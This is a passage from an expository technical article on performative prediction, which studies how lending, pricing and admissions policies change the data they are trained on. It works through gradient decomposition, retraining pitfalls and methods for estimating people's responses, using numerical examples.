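# Training decision policies that change their own data when people's responses must be estimated

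## How a decision rule changes the people it is applied to

A lender that publishes its rule for approving loans soon receives different applications. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives the example of a rule that counts open credit lines in an applicant's favour, which leads some applicants to open more of them. The lender's next batch of data may then contain many people with several credit lines who are no likelier to repay than before. The lender fits a new rule to that batch and publishes it, and the applicants adjust again. Researchers use the term performativity for this effect, in which a rule fitted to data about people changes those people, and so changes the data for the next rule. Colleges that admit students by a score and online platforms that choose what their users see are in the same position. The technical problem is to find a rule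 that does well after everyone has reacted to it, without knowing in advance how they will react.

Field evidence shows that people do react. Digital lenders in developing countries score borrowers on how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app in Kenya that imitates such a product and offered 1,557 people money for using their phones the way a high earner does, for example. Ordinary machine-learning rules lost on average 23% of their predictive performance when participants knew the rule. Rules designed to account for how hard each habit is to change lost about 8%. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. Participants could earn small cash rewards, not loans, so the percentages may not carry over to real credit, but the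 direction of the effect probably does.

People may respond to a decision rule by really improving rather than by gaming it, as when an applicant studies harder because a college weighs language scores. Other effects involve no intention. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which can then push the borrower into default. The same mathematics covers gaming, real improvement and unintended effects.

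### Policies, deployments and two meanings of "best"

A policy, or decision rule, is a function with adjustable parameters θ that assigns each person a decision or the probability of a decision. The parameters can be a single number, such as a price, or the many weights of a neural network. A deployment is one round in which the institution uses a fixed policy and collects data from the people the policy affects.

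*Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) describes such a round. The institution releases its policy. New applicants change the features they can (a test score, but not their age or school) and submit the result. The institution says yes to each applicant with the probability that the policy assigns to the submitted features, and otherwise says no. It later observes how each person fared under the decision, then updates θ for the next group. It usually doesn't learn what features people had before they reacted, and it never observes what would have happened to someone under the opposite decision.

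The distribution map, D(θ), takes a deployed policy θ to the distribution of data that results from it. For the lender, D(θ) covers both applicants' characteristics and how well they repay while policy θ is in force. The lender does not know this function and can only choose a θ and draw a sample from D(θ). The basic theory also assumes that the distribution depends only on the current policy, not on earlier ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as reacting to each policy "as if it were the first model deployed". This is a strong assumption for credit, because applicants' files still record last year's borrowing.

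The performative value of a policy is its expected payoff on the data that the same policy brings about:

V(θ) = average of payoff(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

Much of the literature replaces the payoff in this formula with a loss and minimises the result, called performative risk, which differs only in sign. Because θ enters the formula through both the payoff and the data, "best" has two meanings. A policy is performatively stable if it is best for the data it produces, with those data held fixed. It is performatively optimal if no other policy has a higher performative value when each is evaluated on the data it produces.

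An institution can test whether its policy is stable by collecting data under that policy and checking whether any other policy would have done better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, liken stable policies to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable policy never contradict it. The institution can't test for optimality this way, because whether a policy is optimal depends on the data that every other policy would have produced.

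### From gaming to distribution maps

The concern that forecasts can change what they predict is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates the forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial answer. If the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, then the curve of outcomes must meet the line where outcome equals forecast, and the forecast at that point will be correct when published.

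Machine learning research first approached this subject by studying gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, who publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who may alter his features at a cost before being classified. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so he alters his features exactly when the least costly change that would get him accepted costs less than 2. The paper's example is the number of books in a household, which correlates with success at school. Once admissions officers count books, parents can fill an attic with unread ones. The usual defence is to keep the rule secret, but rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Both players must know the cost function, which is a strong assumption, but it lets the Jury calculate the Contestant's reaction to any classifier before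 publishing it.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement. Its framework uses only the distribution map D(θ), without utilities or costs, and strategic classification is the special case where D(θ) arises from people's best responses. The map can shift both people's features and the relation between features and outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats this point when it describes strategic classification as a strict special case of the newer framework. Instead of a known cost function, Perdomo and colleagues assume that similar policies produce similar data. This assumption is far more plausible, but it gives the institution far less information, so the institution must learn D(θ) for itself.

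### A pricing example

A seller chooses a margin θ between 0 and 10, the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of a unit. Demand falls as the margin rises, so that on an average day customers buy 10 − θ units. Profit is the margin times the number of units, which makes the performative value

V(θ) = θ(10 − θ).

The margin is the policy, and D(θ) is the distribution of daily demand. The optimal margin is 5, where the seller sells 5 units a day and earns 25. But the seller does not know how demand depends on the margin.

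The standard way to improve a policy in small steps is gradient ascent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the objective, one for each parameter; here it is just the extra profit per unit of extra margin. The method estimates the slope at the current θ, moves θ a little way uphill and repeats:

new θ = old θ + η × slope,

where the step size η is a small positive number.

The catch is in which slope the seller uses. At a margin of 2 the sales records show 8 units a day, and if those 8 sales were guaranteed, every extra unit of margin would bring in 8 more. At any margin θ the same reasoning gives a slope of 10 − θ, which is positive all the way up to 10. This is the direct term of the gradient, the part that holds the population still. The true slope of V is 10 − 2θ, and the missing −θ is the response term, the profit lost because customers leave. Suppose the seller starts at a margin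 of 2, uses η = 0.1 and follows only the direct term, with exact averages:

| Updates so far | Margin θ | Units sold per day (the slope the seller follows) | True slope | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 4.7 | −0.6 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 2.8 | −4.4 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 1.0 | −8.1 | 8.8 |
| 40 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −9.8 | 1.2 |

Each update moves the margin θ a tenth of the remaining distance to 10. Around the fifth update, θ happens to pass close to its best value, but it keeps moving toward 10. In the limit, θ reaches 10, nobody buys anything and profit is 0. This margin is performatively stable because no other margin would earn more if demand stayed at zero. It is the only stable margin.

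Izzo and colleagues derive the same doubling, here from 5 to 10, for any linear response of this kind. If mean demand is a − bθ, the direct term is zero at a/b and the true slope is zero at half that price. They also simulated a seller of five goods with prices between 0 and 5. Repeated gradient steps along the direct term settled on prices that earned less revenue than the optimum, while a seller who fully re-optimised on each new batch stayed at the maximum price for all five goods. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) still uses this pricing problem as a test case, with demand that follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts.

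A real shopkeeper would compare profits across deployments, see that customers were leaving, and stop raising prices. The procedure in the table cannot make this comparison because it uses only the latest batch of sales, which comes from a single margin.

### How far retraining can go wrong

Institutions mostly deal with shifting data by retraining, which means refitting the policy to the latest batch. In some problems this works perfectly. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) considers a service that predicts how long a car trip will take. Predicting a fast trip attracts drivers, who slow the traffic. The stable predictor, which retraining leaves unchanged, is also the optimal one in this example because it predicts the resulting traffic exactly.

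Perdomo and colleagues proved more general guarantees. Let ε measure how strongly the data distribution shifts when θ changes, γ the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of θ, and β how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable policy, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. Every stable policy lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the rate at which the loss itself changes with the data. In their example of a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast, using the stable policy instead of the optimal one can add little error. With a bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, the stable forecasting parameter is 0.25 and the optimal one is 0.33, but their expected squared errors are 0.188 and 0.183 respectively.

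These theorems do not help the seller, because profit on fixed data is linear in θ, which makes γ zero and the distance bound infinite. But adding curvature does not remove the problem, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a simple instance of their construction, deploying θ makes every data point equal to z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. For fixed data the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the policy converges to 0, as the convergence theorem predicts (γ and β are both 1, and ε is 0.75). But a policy's loss on its own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so retraining converges to the worst policy available. If θ may range from −20 to 20, the stable policy's loss is 100 higher than that of the optimal policies, and the gap grows without limit as the range widens. The distance bound still holds, but for the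 range −20 to 20 it is 30, which rules nothing out because every policy is within 20 of zero.

Whether a case is harmless or ruinous depends partly on the objective. The traffic service and the coin forecaster want accuracy, and a forecast that matches the outcomes it helps produce is already fairly accurate. A seller, however, wants customers to buy, and a lender wants borrowers to repay. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means doing well on the current data, from steering, which means moving people towards data that permit a better result. Retraining accounts only for learning. The seller's best margin depends on steering, because a lower margin pays off only by bringing customers back.

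### What data from one deployment leave open

The seller's table used exact averages, but real sellers must estimate them from samples. Suppose daily demand at a margin of 4 follows a Poisson distribution with mean 6. Its standard deviation is about 2.4, so an average over 100 days will typically miss the true mean by about 0.24, and an average over 10,000 days by about 0.024. This sampling noise adds a small random error to every estimated slope, so the path of gradient ascent is irregular.

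More data reduce the noise in retraining, but they do not change the policy it converges to. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues distinguish updating the parameters, which does not affect the population, from deploying them, which does. They proved that, under conditions like those of the retraining theorem, an institution converges to the stable policy even if it updates and deploys its parameters after every observation. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* has a similar result for any online algorithm with sublinear regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight, on the data it received, tends to zero. If the seller took a bigger sample at each margin, its profit would still approach zero, with less fluctuation along the way.

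Data from one deployment show how people behave under the current rule, but the seller needs to know how they would behave under another. After years at a margin of θ = 4, the seller knows that mean demand there is 6. If demand is 10 − θ, the best margin is 5. If it is 14 − 2θ, the best margin is 3.5. If customers don't care about the margin at all, the seller should charge the maximum. All three possibilities fit the records equally well, but the seller should raise the margin in the first and third cases and lower it in the second.

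A second deployment at a margin of 5 would settle this case, since the three possibilities imply mean demands of 5, 4 and 6 there. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) conclude more generally in their tutorial *Introduction to Performative Prediction* that an institution must collect data from several deployments. This is easy when the policy has one parameter and the response is a straight line. But a policy with thousands of parameters can change in thousands of directions, and for every trial the institution must apply a possibly bad rule to real applicants and wait for them to react. Chen and colleagues object to learning D(θ) directly for these reasons. They instead fit a response model, which estimates from data how people's features or behaviour depend on the deployed policy, and use it to calculate reactions to untried policies. This requires fewer deployments, but errors in the response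 model cause errors in the direction in which the institution moves its policy.

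## The two parts of the gradient

The seller in the pricing example ended up with no customers because the procedure left out the response term. To derive a formula for that term, start from the fact that θ enters the performative value twice, once through the decisions and once through the population. Giving each role its own copy of the parameters leads to the decoupled value

R(θ₁, θ₂) = E[payoff(z; θ₁)], where z comes from D(θ₂)

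and E stands for the average. Here θ₁ makes the decisions and θ₂ brings about the population. Performative value is the special case V(θ) = R(θ, θ). Kehrenberg and colleagues draw R as a surface over all pairs of policies, and V is the height of that surface along its diagonal.

A small step along the diagonal changes both copies at once, so the chain rule gives

V′(θ) = ∂R/∂θ₁ + ∂R/∂θ₂, at θ₁ = θ₂ = θ.

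The first slope is the direct term and the second is the response term. With many parameters, the same equation holds for each one.

For the seller, R(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁(10 − θ₂) is the profit from charging a margin of θ₁ to customers who are reacting to a margin of θ₂. Its slope is 10 − θ₂ in θ₁ and −θ₁ in θ₂. At a common margin θ, these are the 10 − θ and −θ found earlier. Suppose the seller raises the margin from 2 to 2.1. If customers did not react to the increase, profit would rise from 16 to 16.80. Their reaction reduces profit by 0.21, to 16.59. The slopes at θ = 2 give a gain of 0.80 and a loss of 0.20, and the remaining 0.01 of the loss becomes negligible as the step shrinks.

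The response term can also be positive. Chen and colleagues apply the split to policies that allocate a treatment, such as a loan or a college place. Their payoff is π(x; θ)τ(x), where π is the probability of treatment for someone who submits features x, and τ is the treatment effect, the expected difference that treatment makes to that person's outcome. Suppose a college admits applicants with a low language score with probability 0.2 and those with a high score with probability 0.6. The treatment effect is 1 for low scorers and 2 for high scorers, and 40% of applicants submit a high score. For each percentage point the college adds to the 0.6, another half a percentage point of applicants study and get a high score. The direct term for that probability is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The response term is 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1) = 0.5, which is positive because raising the probability increases the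 share of applicants from whom the college gains most. This payoff counts only the gain from treatment. That is enough for a bank, which earns nothing from a refused loan, but a college that cares about the people it rejects would have to add their outcomes, which studying may also improve.

### Two formulas for the response term

The first formula describes the population by a probability density p(z; θ), which says how common each data point z is under policy θ. Only this density depends on θ₂, so

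∂R/∂θ₂ = ∂/∂θ₂ ∫ payoff(z; θ₁) p(z; θ₂) dz

= ∫ payoff(z; θ₁) [∂p(z; θ₂)/∂θ₂] dz

= ∫ payoff(z; θ₁) [∂ log p(z; θ₂)/∂θ₂] p(z; θ₂) dz

= E[payoff(z; θ₁) × ∂ log p(z; θ₂)/∂θ₂].

The second line moves the derivative inside the integral. The third uses the identity ∂ log p/∂θ₂ = (∂p/∂θ₂)/p, where ∂ log p/∂θ₂ is the score function. The last line is an average over the current population, so the institution can approximate it with its current sample.

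Often the institution knows the family of the distribution but not how its parameters depend on the policy. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* writes those parameters as β(θ) and factors the response term into β′(θ) × E[payoff × ∂ log p/∂β]. If the seller's demand is Poisson with mean β, the score with respect to β is z/β − 1. The average of θz(z/β − 1) is θ, the profit from one more unit of mean demand. Since β′(θ) is −1, the response term is −θ, as before.

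The second formula follows each data point as it moves. Suppose z = φ(u; θ), where u is the data point before any reaction and its distribution does not depend on the policy. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) sets out the steps:

V(θ) = E[payoff(φ(u; θ); θ)]

V′(θ) = E[∂payoff/∂θ + (∂payoff/∂z) × (∂φ/∂θ)].

The first part of the average is the direct term again. The second is the response term, which multiplies the effect on the payoff of moving a data point by how far the policy moves it. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) call this the push-forward model in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*; the technique is also known as reparametrisation. If the seller sells coffee by weight, daily demand could be z = u − θ kilograms, with u averaging 10. Then ∂payoff/∂z is θ, ∂φ/∂θ is −1, and the response term is again −θ.

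To use the score-function form, the institution must know how the probability of each data point changes with θ, but it does not have to differentiate the payoff with respect to the data. The push-forward form requires that derivative and the function φ, but it lets the institution leave the distribution of u unspecified, which Cyffers and colleagues consider far more realistic than knowing a full density. If the policy shifts everyone by the same amount, the slope of that shift is all the institution needs to know about φ. Otherwise, it must also be able to recover the original u from each observed z.

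When both forms are valid, their estimates have the same average but can differ greatly in noise. Sometimes only one is valid. If an applicant either retakes a language test or doesn't, their score stays constant as θ changes and then jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the push-forward form would give a response term of zero, even if the share of applicants who retake the test rises smoothly. The score-function form differentiates that share and is correct. The score-function form fails instead when the range of the data moves with the policy. Suppose z is uniform between 0 and θ and the payoff is z. The average payoff is θ/2, with slope 1/2, and the push-forward form with z = θu gives this slope. The score function is −1/θ, so the score-function form gives −1/2, which has the wrong sign. Its derivation fails at the second line because the limits of the integral also depend on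 θ.

### What a single deployment identifies

A deployment fixes θ₂. Du, Xie and Dong (2026) point out in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* that the institution knows its own payoff function, so it can compute what any other θ₁ would have earned on the same sample. One batch of data therefore gives an estimate of R for every θ₁ at that θ₂, and so an estimate of the direct term. With treatment policies, the institution sees each person's outcome only under the decision that person received. It can still estimate treatment effects from one deployment if similar people had some chance of either decision and no hidden factor influenced who got which.

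The same batch also supplies part of the response term. At a margin of 4 the seller knows that each lost unit of demand costs 4. What the seller lacks is the other factor, β′(θ) or ∂φ/∂θ, which says how many units an increase in the margin would lose. For the three demand curves that fitted the seller's records equally well, the terms at θ = 4 are:

| Mean demand at margin θ | Direct term | Response term | True slope |
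|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − θ | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| 14 − 2θ | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| 6 at every margin | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A larger sample at the same margin would make the 6 in the second column more precise, but the seller can fill in the third column only by varying the margin. For policies with several parameters, Izzo and colleagues compare the current deployment with at least as many earlier ones as the policy has parameters. Cyffers and colleagues likewise need a number of deployments proportional to the dimension before their estimate of the shift is informative.

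### When the gradient exists

Both formulas assume that a small change in the policy has a small effect on the data. A sharp cutoff combined with exact best responses violates this assumption. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a college admits everyone with at least 60, and each applicant will raise their score by up to 10 points to get in, but by no more than they need. The 10% of applicants between 50 and 60 all move to exactly 60, so the new data have a spike at 60 and nobody between 50 and 60.

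On these data, a cutoff of 60.01 would reject the entire spike, and the share admitted would fall from 50% to just under 40%. A cutoff of 59.99 would admit nobody new. So R jumps as θ₁ passes 60, and the direct term does not exist. R also jumps in θ₂, since applicants who aim for 59.99 fail a cutoff of 60. If the college instead announces 60.01 and applicants react, everyone who started above 50.01 gets in, and the share admitted is 49.99%. Performative value can therefore be smooth in θ even when neither term of its gradient exists. If many applicants start from the same score, V can also jump when the cutoff moves out of their reach.

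Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved that the spike generalizes beyond this example. If people respond exactly to a yes-or-no rule and bigger changes cost them more, the resulting distribution is either discontinuous or the same as before the rule. This holds even when costs differ between people, because costs determine who moves, but everyone who moves still stops at the cutoff. Approximate best responses can spread out the spike, but they leave the gap below it, since nobody makes a change that falls short of the cutoff.

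Real data mostly look smoother than this. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite credit scores from 2003 (on a scale of 300 to 850), which showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. This evidence is fairly weak because lenders also use other information and other cutoffs. But restaurant ratings on Yelp, which rounds them to the nearest half star, show no significant jump at the rounding points either. New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the passing scores, because teachers were raising marks that fell just short, and the jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. Teachers knew the cutoff and had full control over the mark, which is rarely true of students and borrowers.

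Jagadeesan and colleagues instead propose a noisy response model, in which each person responds exactly to a slightly misjudged cutoff. Some people overshoot and others stop short, so the spike spreads into a smooth hump and the gap fills in. Under this model, an institution can use information about individuals to estimate their costs and the size of their errors, and can compute the best policy without deploying anything, but the estimates and the policy then depend on the model of behaviour.

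A college can also smooth its own decisions by assigning probabilities of admission, as Chen and colleagues do. This removes the jump in the decisions, but applicants may still switch abruptly from one best response to another. If they choose from a fixed menu of scores and their costs vary, the share choosing each score changes gradually and the response term exists, whereas applicants with identical costs all switch at once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact best responses often make the distribution map discontinuous, which violates an assumption of their convergence proof. Their method still converged in simulations of such cases.

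Another option is to replace the best response with a smooth stand-in. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) does this with an optimisation problem whose solution is differentiable. But the resulting gradient is for the stand-in rather than the best response, and the difference can matter a good deal. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) examines a method that replaces the yes-or-no classifier with its underlying continuous score. In the paper's illustration, this method finds only some of the rejected people who could profitably game the classifier.

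### When following the gradient leads to the best policy

Even a gradient that exists everywhere can lead to a poor policy if V has several peaks. The theory usually states the condition for losses, where the counterpart of a single-peaked, concave value is a convex risk. Assuming that the loss is convex in θ for fixed data isn't enough. The curvature of performative risk along the diagonal is

∂²R/∂θ₁² + 2 ∂²R/∂θ₁∂θ₂ + ∂²R/∂θ₂²,

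where R now averages the loss, and the assumption covers only the first of these three terms. In the example in which retraining found the worst policy available (z = 0.75θ, loss −θz + θ²/2), the first term is 1, the mixed term is 2 × (−0.75) and the last is 0. The total is −0.5, so the risk curves downwards everywhere.

Miller and colleagues give conditions that control the other two terms. Under the first, mixture dominance, deploying the average of two policies produces a population on which a fixed decision rule's expected loss is no higher than its average loss on the populations the two policies produce separately. This makes R convex in θ₂, so the last term cannot be negative. The mixed term can reduce the curvature by at most 2εβ, where ε is again the sensitivity of the population and β is the sensitivity of the loss gradient to the data. If γ is the minimum curvature of the loss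 in θ, performative risk has curvature of at least γ − 2εβ and is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β). This limit on ε is half the limit below which retraining converges. In the example, ε was 0.75, between the two limits of 0.5 and 1.

Convexity can return at any strength of response if the data form a location family, which means that

z = z₀ + μθ,

where the distribution of z₀ is fixed and the policy only shifts it in proportion to θ. Suppose the loss also has a minimum curvature γ_z in the data, and let σ be the smallest distance that a unit change in θ can move the data. Miller and colleagues then prove that the curvature of performative risk is at least the larger of

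γ − β²/γ_z and γ − 2εβ + γ_zσ².

The first expression doesn't contain ε, so the risk is convex whenever γγ_z ≥ β², however strongly people respond. The result extends to location-scale families, where the policy can also stretch the distribution linearly, with an additional term for the stretching.

In one of their examples, z is normally distributed around εθ and the loss is (z − θ)²/2. All three constants of the loss are 1 and σ equals ε, so the bound is (1 − ε)², which is never negative. The derivative of the risk is the sum of a direct term, (1 − ε)θ, and a response term, ε(ε − 1)θ. With ε = 3 and θ = 1, these terms are −2 and 6. The best policy is θ = 0, but a seller of forecasts who used only the direct term for gradient descent would move away from it. Full retraining would triple θ every round.

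These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The pricing example is a location family, but its payoff is linear in both the margin and demand, so γ and γ_z are zero and the bounds give no guarantee. V is still concave, with second derivative −2. Cyffers and colleagues observe that this holds for any downward-sloping demand, but would not be true if demand rose even slightly with the price. They prove a similar result for linear classifiers, where people in the class that the classifier rejects all shift by Πθ and the other class doesn't move. If the loss is quadratic or a standard choice such as the logistic loss, the risk is convex for any size of shift as long as the matrix Π is positive semidefinite, meaning that the shift never lowers the rejected class's scores and so makes classification harder. The assumption that everyone in the class moves by the same amount is strong, and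 would fail if only people near the cutoff reacted.

None of these results covers neural network policies. Chen and colleagues assume concavity to prove convergence, but note that the actual problem can be highly non-convex. Du and colleagues aim only for a policy where the gradient is close to zero, so that the direct and response terms nearly cancel. Such a policy can be bad. In the example with z = 0.75θ, the direct term of the loss gradient is 0.25θ and the response term is −0.75θ, so both are zero at θ = 0, the worst policy. Gradient descent with both terms does move away from θ = 0 if it starts anywhere else.

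## Learning how people respond

A response model estimates how the data would change if the policy changed, which data from one deployment don't show. Researchers build such models in three ways. Some assume that people weigh a benefit against an unknown cost, and estimate the cost. Others choose a family of distributions and fit its parameters. Still others train a classifier to predict what people will report, without modelling why. With stronger assumptions about people, the institution needs fewer deployments, but these assumptions do more damage when they are false.

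### Estimating what it costs people to change

In a utility model, a person who starts with features z and faces policy θ chooses new features z′ to maximise

B(z′; θ) − c(z, z′),

where B is the benefit of having features z′ under the policy and c is the cost of getting there from z. The institution usually knows B, since it wrote the policy, and has to learn c.

Suppose a college's rule makes each point on a language test worth θ to an applicant, and raising a score from z to z′ takes effort k(z′ − z)²/2. The applicant raises the score until the effort of one more point equals its value, so z′ = z + θ/k. If three applicants would have scored 50, 60 and 70 without the rule, and score 54, 64 and 74 when a point is worth 2, then each score has risen by 4 and k is 0.5. The model predicts that a point worth 3 would raise each score by 6.

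Real cases are harder because the cost may have another shape, and because the college may have two separate samples, one from before the rule and one from after, without knowing who in the first became whom in the second. Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025), in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, address both problems. They first point out that nobody can recover a completely general cost function from finitely many deployments. For people who start at z, each deployment reveals the marginal cost only at the point they moved to. They therefore assume that the cost is a Bregman divergence,

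c(z, z′) = φ(z′) − φ(z) − φ′(z)(z′ − z),

which is the height of a convex curve φ at z′ above its tangent at z. The quadratic cost is the case φ = kz²/2. The unknown is now a function of one variable, and setting the derivative of the person's utility to zero gives

φ′(z) = φ′(z′) − B′(z′).

So if the institution applies φ′ to the earlier sample and φ′ − B′ to the later one, the results must have the same distribution. To estimate φ, the institution starts with a guess, transforms both samples, measures the distance between the results, adjusts φ and repeats. It measures the distance with optimal transport, which finds the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. In the example, the earlier sample becomes 50k, 60k and 70k and the later one becomes 54k − 2, 64k − 2 and 74k − 2, which match when k is 0.5. The institution can then use the fitted φ to predict how a person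 with any starting features would react to any policy.

Even this restricted cost can remain ambiguous. The test scores imply only that φ′ rises by 2 over every stretch of 4 points. Both a straight line and a line with a small ripple that repeats every 4 points satisfy this, but they predict different reactions when a point is worth 3. Bracale and colleagues prove that one sample from before and one from after are enough if the benefit is strictly concave with a finite maximum. Everyone then moves towards the maximum, which rules out ripples. But this condition fails for a borrower who always wants a higher credit score. Assuming a quadratic cost also removes the ambiguity, but it is a stronger assumption.

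The estimate improves more slowly with sample size when there are more features. Under regularity conditions, the expected squared error of the fitted cost parameters is at most a constant times n^(−2/d), where n is the number of people in each sample and d is the number of features. Halving this bound takes twice as many people per sample with two features and 32 times as many with ten.

Bracale and colleagues tested the method on real credit records with simulated reactions. With 200 records from before the reactions and 200 from after, the estimated cost was close to the truth when they specified the benefit correctly. When they specified it wrongly, the estimated cost was wrong, but the predicted reactions were still accurate because the fitted cost compensated for the mistake. Predictions got worse for policies that moved borrowers further, into regions with few records. The simulated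 borrowers were programmed to maximise utility, so the test doesn't show whether real borrowers behave this way.

### Choosing a family of distributions

An institution can also model the population as a whole instead of modeling individuals. In the procedure described in *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024), the institution deploys policies drawn at random from a wide range and records the data that follow each one. It then fits a distribution map from a chosen family to these pairs of policy and data, usually by maximum likelihood. Finally, it computes the best policy for the fitted map, which requires no further deployments.

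In the pricing example, the seller could use the family of Poisson distributions with mean demand a − bθ at margin θ. If average sales are 7 units a day at a margin of 3 and 5 units a day at a margin of 5, then b is 1 and a is 10. The fitted map gives the whole distribution of demand at every margin, and the slope of its mean, −b, is the missing factor in the response term.

The family can reflect other assumptions about how a policy affects people. Lin and Zrnic give the example of a self-fulfilling prediction, where each person's outcome follows the historical pattern with probability 1 − β and matches the prediction with probability β. Suppose 30% of the people a bank labels as likely defaulters would have defaulted without the label, and 44% default with it. Then 0.3(1 − β) + β = 0.44, so β = 0.2. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family in which rejected applicants copy features from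 other people chosen at random. If the bank rejects 30% of applicants overall, a profile it always rejects becomes 0.3 times as common as before, and one it always accepts becomes 1.3 times as common.

These models need relatively little data to fit. Lin and Zrnic show that for a broad class of families, the statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so quadrupling the data roughly halves the error, even if the policy has thousands of parameters. But if no member of the chosen family matches the true response, some error remains however much data the institution collects. The fit may not reveal this mismatch. For example, a straight line passes exactly through the average demand at any two margins, so the seller must try at least a third to find out that demand is curved.

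### Predicting reports without modelling motives

Chen and colleagues avoid both kinds of assumption when the features that people can change take only a few values, such as a handful of score bands. They treat the response as an ordinary classification problem. The input for each applicant is an evaluation vector, which lists the policy's probability of a yes at each value the applicant could report. The label is the value they reported. A neural network or a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical method for fitting smooth functions) learns to predict the probability of each possible report. Because these probabilities change smoothly with the policy, the institution can differentiate them to get the response term.

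The institution rarely knows what people's features were before they reacted, and it does not need to. People with different starting points may react differently to the same offer, and the classifier averages over these differences. Chen and colleagues argue that people with limited time and attention compare a few options rather than optimising against a complicated function, so a short list of probabilities can be enough. This seems plausible for a college applicant deciding whether to retake a test, but less so for a firm that pays specialists to reverse-engineer a search engine.

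This flexibility leaves the predictions unconstrained outside the range of the data. A utility model with a sensible cost function will never predict that a bigger reward for high scores leads to fewer high scores, but a classifier may do so for offers unlike any in its training data. The classifier also needs many examples of different offers.

### Which policies the institution has to try

The number of policies an institution must deploy depends on how many unknowns its model has. With one cost parameter k, a sample from before the rule and one from after are enough. If people can change K features and respond linearly, the reward for each feature may affect all K. The institution then needs a baseline and K further rules, each changing the reward for a different feature. There is no fixed number of policies for a flexible classifier, but it needs a wide variety of offers.

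An institution can learn about many rules at once, rather than in successive rounds, if it can apply different rules to different people and each person reacts only to their own rule. A bank that has to publish one rule for everyone cannot do this. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the latest version of the Kenya study, extends the study's method to institutions that already have a rule in force and so have no record of behaviour unaffected by a rule. The extended method still requires random variation in the reward for every behaviour the rule uses, and its results depend more heavily on the model being right.

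Randomisation matters because policies otherwise tend to change for reasons that also affect behaviour. Suppose daily demand at margin θ is normally 10 − θ but 3 units higher in December. A seller charges a margin of 4 in November and sells 6 units a day, then charges 5 in December and sells 8. The seller concludes that customers like higher prices. If the seller instead draws the margin at random each day, the December increase affects all margins equally on average.

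The draws should also be far apart. With 100 days at each of two margins, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 3.5 if the margins are 4 and 4.1, and about 0.05 if they are 2 and 8. The true slope is −1, so the first experiment is nearly useless. The second is informative, but each day at a margin of 2 or 8 earns 9 less than a day at the best margin.

People's fixed traits cause a similar problem within a single deployment. Because a policy usually takes such traits into account, it makes different offers to different people, and it is tempting to learn from comparing them. Suppose a high language score raises the chance of admission by 0.2 for applicants from school A and by 0.6 for applicants from school B. School B also has better language teaching. For every percentage point by which a high score raises the chance of admission, another quarter of a percentage point of applicants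 at either school get one:

| School | Share with high scores if they earned no advantage | Advantage from a high score | Share observed with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.2 | 35% |
| B | 50% | 0.6 | 65% |

A model that ignores schools attributes the whole difference of 30 percentage points to the difference of 0.4 in the advantage. It estimates a response of 0.75, three times the true 0.25, so the college would overestimate how much it can make people study. Adding the school to the model's inputs does not solve this on its own, because everyone at school A received the same offer and there are no different offers to compare. The college has to vary the offer within each school. If it offers some school A applicants an advantage of 0.4, 40% of them get high scores, and comparing this with the original 35% gives the correct 0.25.

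### Mistakes and differences between people

In the simplest utility model, everyone with the same features reacts identically and makes no mistakes. Adding errors of judgement makes the model more realistic and its gradient easier to use. Suppose a high score raises an applicant's chance of admission by Δ, admission is worth b, and studying costs c. With a random misjudgement e, the applicant studies if bΔ − c + e is positive. If e follows a logistic distribution with spread s, the share who study is

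1 / (1 + exp(−(bΔ − c)/s)).

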